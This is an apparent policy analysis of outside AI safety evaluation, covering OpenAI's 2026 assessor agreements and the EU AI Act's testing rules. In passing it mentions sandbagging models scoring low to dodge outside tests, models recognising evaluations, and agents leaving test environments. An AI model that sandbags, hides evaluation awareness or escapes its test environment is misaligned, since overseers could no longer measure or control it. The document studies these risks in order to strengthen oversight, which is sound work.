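Critics of OpenAI's November agreements mostly compared them with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The article also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. That rule would give an employee with a serious complaint good reason not to approach Apollo.

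The choice of interviewees can change what evaluators learn. If 100 people worked on a model and ten of them know that a safety test went wrong, evaluators who choose 15 people at random have about an 82% chance of speaking to at least one of the ten. If the company chooses the 15, the chance depends on how it chooses. Even a manager with nothing to hide may pick none of the ten, because he picks the people best able to explain the project.

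OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims. These are fair points about a first attempt, but letting assessors ask for interviews is much weaker than guaranteeing those interviews.

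Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams, and set different terms for each organisation. Transluce, for example, can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The article also quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. METR had said that such evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

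Mowshowitz is more favourable. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations when nobody was forcing it to, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI does well on the forum's condition of hosting several organisations with different specialities, but clearly fails the condition on access.

AI companies have told Reuters that they worry about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals. The concern has some basis. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But the summer exercise already addressed much of this risk, because OpenAI staff accompanied the visitors and the devices stayed on the premises. These measures work equally well if the evaluators choose whom to interview.

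Slack is a harder case. Access to it would let evaluators find problems they did not know to ask about, but the same broad access would expose unrelated secrets and private conversations. A company could reasonably refuse to open all of Slack, but it would have a much weaker reason to refuse a search of the channels used by the teams that trained and monitored the model being assessed.

### Money and working relationships

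METR runs on donations, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. No single AI company could easily shut it down by withdrawing the free access and tokens that METR's *Featured Research* mentions. But donors can't give METR access to unreleased models, so losing a company's trust would prevent it from doing much of this work.

METR acknowledges in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for strong relationships with companies influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It had a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a weak claim is normal editing, but evaluators under this pressure may apply a stricter standard to criticism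 than to praise, and readers would have no way to notice.

Goodfire's position is different because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It is awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a company that considered buying it and may yet do so, but this matters less if Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

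### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published less than two weeks after the September pledges, addresses how to ensure that such access produces useful results. The distinction in its title also applies to the arrangements that followed. An evaluator may see a great deal inside a company, but the public gains evidence only if the evaluator can examine the right records and publish enough for others to judge the conclusion.

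The projects so far failed at different points. In the summer exercise, METR and Redwood had enough access to find serious flaws but did not verify that OpenAI had fixed them. At Anthropic, METR saw most of the data it had asked for, but Anthropic then removed much of it from the report, so more access would not have helped readers. At OpenAI, Apollo has better terms for explaining redactions, but it may never see the records that would answer some of its questions.

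Apollo plans two reports, one on what training encourages and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Even if its four months began the day OpenAI signed, they would run until mid-March 2027. Apollo says each report will list the questions it could not assess, so readers can see which of the four claims it tested.

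## What European law says about testing access and supervised test environments

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has also been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The outside evaluators now working at OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are there because the companies agreed to host them.

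The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed safety rules assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

### Outside testing under the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail about how to test a model, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission presented in July 2025. Companies can sign it as a way to show they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to have independent outsiders test a model as well as testing it themselves.

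These evaluators must understand the risk in question, have experience testing models and be able to protect confidential information. They must not depend on the developer financially, and the developer must not control their conclusions. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time, computing power and engineering support. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods.

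Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of these tests without the evaluators' express permission. METR lacked this protection when it read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's raw reasoning. But a developer can ask for that permission in exchange for deeper access, and an evaluator with two weeks to finish a test is in a weak position to refuse.

Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip outside tests for a particular risk if the new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that went through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must see no new way for it to cause serious harm. A cheaper, weaker version of last year's model would often qualify.

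The auditing games suggest a weakness in this comparison, since a sandbagging model could score low enough to avoid the outside tests that might expose it. Developers are supposed to guard against sandbagging when they run the benchmarks, but no outsider has to check whether they succeeded.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. Under the Code, the developer decides how large that allowance should be.

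### Who is bound by it

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can show its compliance in another way.

People disagree about whether the AI Act itself requires outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists that it does for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper on an earlier draft of the Code, points out that Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory introduction, allows either internal or external testing. The Code's signatories have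 accepted outside testing anyway, but a company that has not signed could use the recital to argue that its own tests are enough.

### How much access is adequate

The Code lists activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind log-probabilities), chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. This covers most of what evaluators have asked for, but developers must provide each item only "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, with no indication of when each standard applies. They suggest AL1 access for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for much larger jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result.

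Suppose an evaluator believes that a model recognises its tests and asks for the model's activations to check. The developer offers an API and the raw chain of thought, but withholds the activations on security grounds. Both sides can cite the Code, which requires evaluation methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers but also directs developers to consider the security risks of deeper access.

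The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could at least see the disagreement. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the Office a report describing the access its internal and external testers had. Evaluators can also give the Office this information directly. If a company's own team suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in the model's activations while outside testers had only an API, the report should show that difference.

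Time is just as flexible. The 20 days are an example, so tests as short as METR's do not automatically break the rules.

### Evaluators who arrive after the release

The rules for released models are in some ways more generous. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its chain of thought. They must also provide the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They can provide access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by making the weights public. The duty does not apply if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

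Developers also may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. This covers lawsuits and account suspensions, the two risks that the 2024 safe-harbour proposal tried to remove. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The rules for tests before release set no limit on such delays.

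The protection is for evaluators whom the developer has accepted, and the developer must publish suitable selection criteria. This part of the Code may not protect someone who finds a flaw without applying first.

### The Commission's power to test a model itself

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model without relying on testers chosen by the developer. The Office can do this when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

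The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains what this can include:

- the model's weights and the computers that host it
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

On paper, the Commission's powers go further than the arrangements private evaluators have negotiated. Unlike METR in its Hugging Face investigation, the Commission could demand access to the infrastructure hosting a model, if that suited the purpose of its evaluation. It is less clear whether the Commission could do so for an unreleased research model like the one that drove the attack, because the Act's duties for developers mainly concern models they put on the European market.

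The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would record its tests, which keeps the test questions secret. It can do this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. But logs also help people notice when a tester steals data or an agent leaves its test environment, so the Commission or its experts would need to monitor a test of hacking ability closely if it ran without the developer's logs.

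The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. To appoint METR or Apollo Research during most of 2027, for example, it would have to consider their November agreements with OpenAI. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, because that would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

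A developer that refuses access can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

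One set of requests covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, all the major companies answered the safety questions, and the Commission was still studying the replies in November.

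Officials spoke more bluntly after the summer's incidents. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw "or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press.

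All these steps were requests for information, which are useful for finding out what a company knows. But Virkkunen complained that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Written questions can't solve that problem, though an evaluation with access to the systems might. She told ECO that information requests always come first and that investigations are also possible.

The AI Office seems to be preparing for deeper tests. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations. The Office will gain little from its power to demand employee-level access unless it has people who can use that access.

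### Objections from both sides

The industry paper on the third draft called for outside testing to be optional. It argued that the science of evaluation was young, that few experts could assess these risks, and that compulsory tests would use up limited staff and money without clear benefits. It also called for the Code to put less emphasis on grey-box and white-box access, and to accept alternatives such as bug bounties or outside contributions to internal tests.

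The paper would have encouraged outside testing before release only if a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked the necessary expertise and qualified assessors were available. The final Code has exceptions similar to the conditions on additional risks and available assessors, but none for developers with enough expertise. This is right because even an expert team has an interest in the result when it tests its employer's product.

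*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, likewise describes outside assessments as a complement to internal work. It warns that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that exact repetition may be impossible without revealing trade secrets. These problems are real, but they are mostly reasons to choose carefully which tests to repeat. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person for each evaluation and standard terms, so that companies spend less time negotiating.

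Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, complained that the testing duties were very broad but vaguely worded. Researchers who want stronger tests also object to the vague wording, but they worry that developers will use it to offer too little. A more precise minimum requirement would help both groups, unless it went out of date within a year. The drafters had some reason to avoid one because models and testing methods change quickly.

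Another problem is that developers choose their own evaluators. The *Position Statement* from interface argues that the AI Office should accredit evaluators and oversee their competence and independence. This would make it harder for a developer to choose a weak or friendly evaluator and would give new organisations a clear standard to meet, but it would not settle how much access evaluators get.

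Virkkunen has said that companies under competitive pressure do not appear to spend enough time and resources on testing, according to Newmoney's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. If the replies to the August requests confirm this, the Commission will have to decide whether a week of outside testing can ever be adequate. Evaluators would learn more about their rights from that decision than from the Code.

### Sandboxes and test facilities for smaller companies

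The EU's supervised test environments are mainly for companies that build products with AI. Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, its own or one shared with other countries, in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a system for a limited time. The original deadline was August 2026, but that year's Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, moved it into 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, so companies may still be able to use a sandbox before those rules apply to them.

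Suppose a small firm has built software that ranks job applicants and runs on a commercial model. The firm and the authority agree on a plan to test it on 1,000 old applications. The supervisors see the plan, the firm's data and the rankings, and notice that people who took time off to raise children rank unusually low. The firm corrects this before selling the product. It receives a report it can use to show that it complies with the Act, and it avoids administrative fines under the Act if it followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. It remains liable for any harm to the applicants.

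But the supervisors can see only what the firm can show them. If the firm reaches the model through an ordinary API, tests in the sandbox could show that the rankings are unfair without showing whether the underlying model is the cause.

The Testing and Experimentation Facilities are more like ordinary testbeds. The EU helps fund these sites for healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and smart cities. A company with a weeding robot, for example, could try it on a test farm, where staff count how many weeds it removes and how many crop plants it damages in dry and wet soil. The company gets realistic measurements without needing its own farm. The staff are not regulators, and the test does not protect the company from fines.

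Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began in 2025, is also voluntary. It brings companies that use generative AI together with specialist testers, who examine the finished application.
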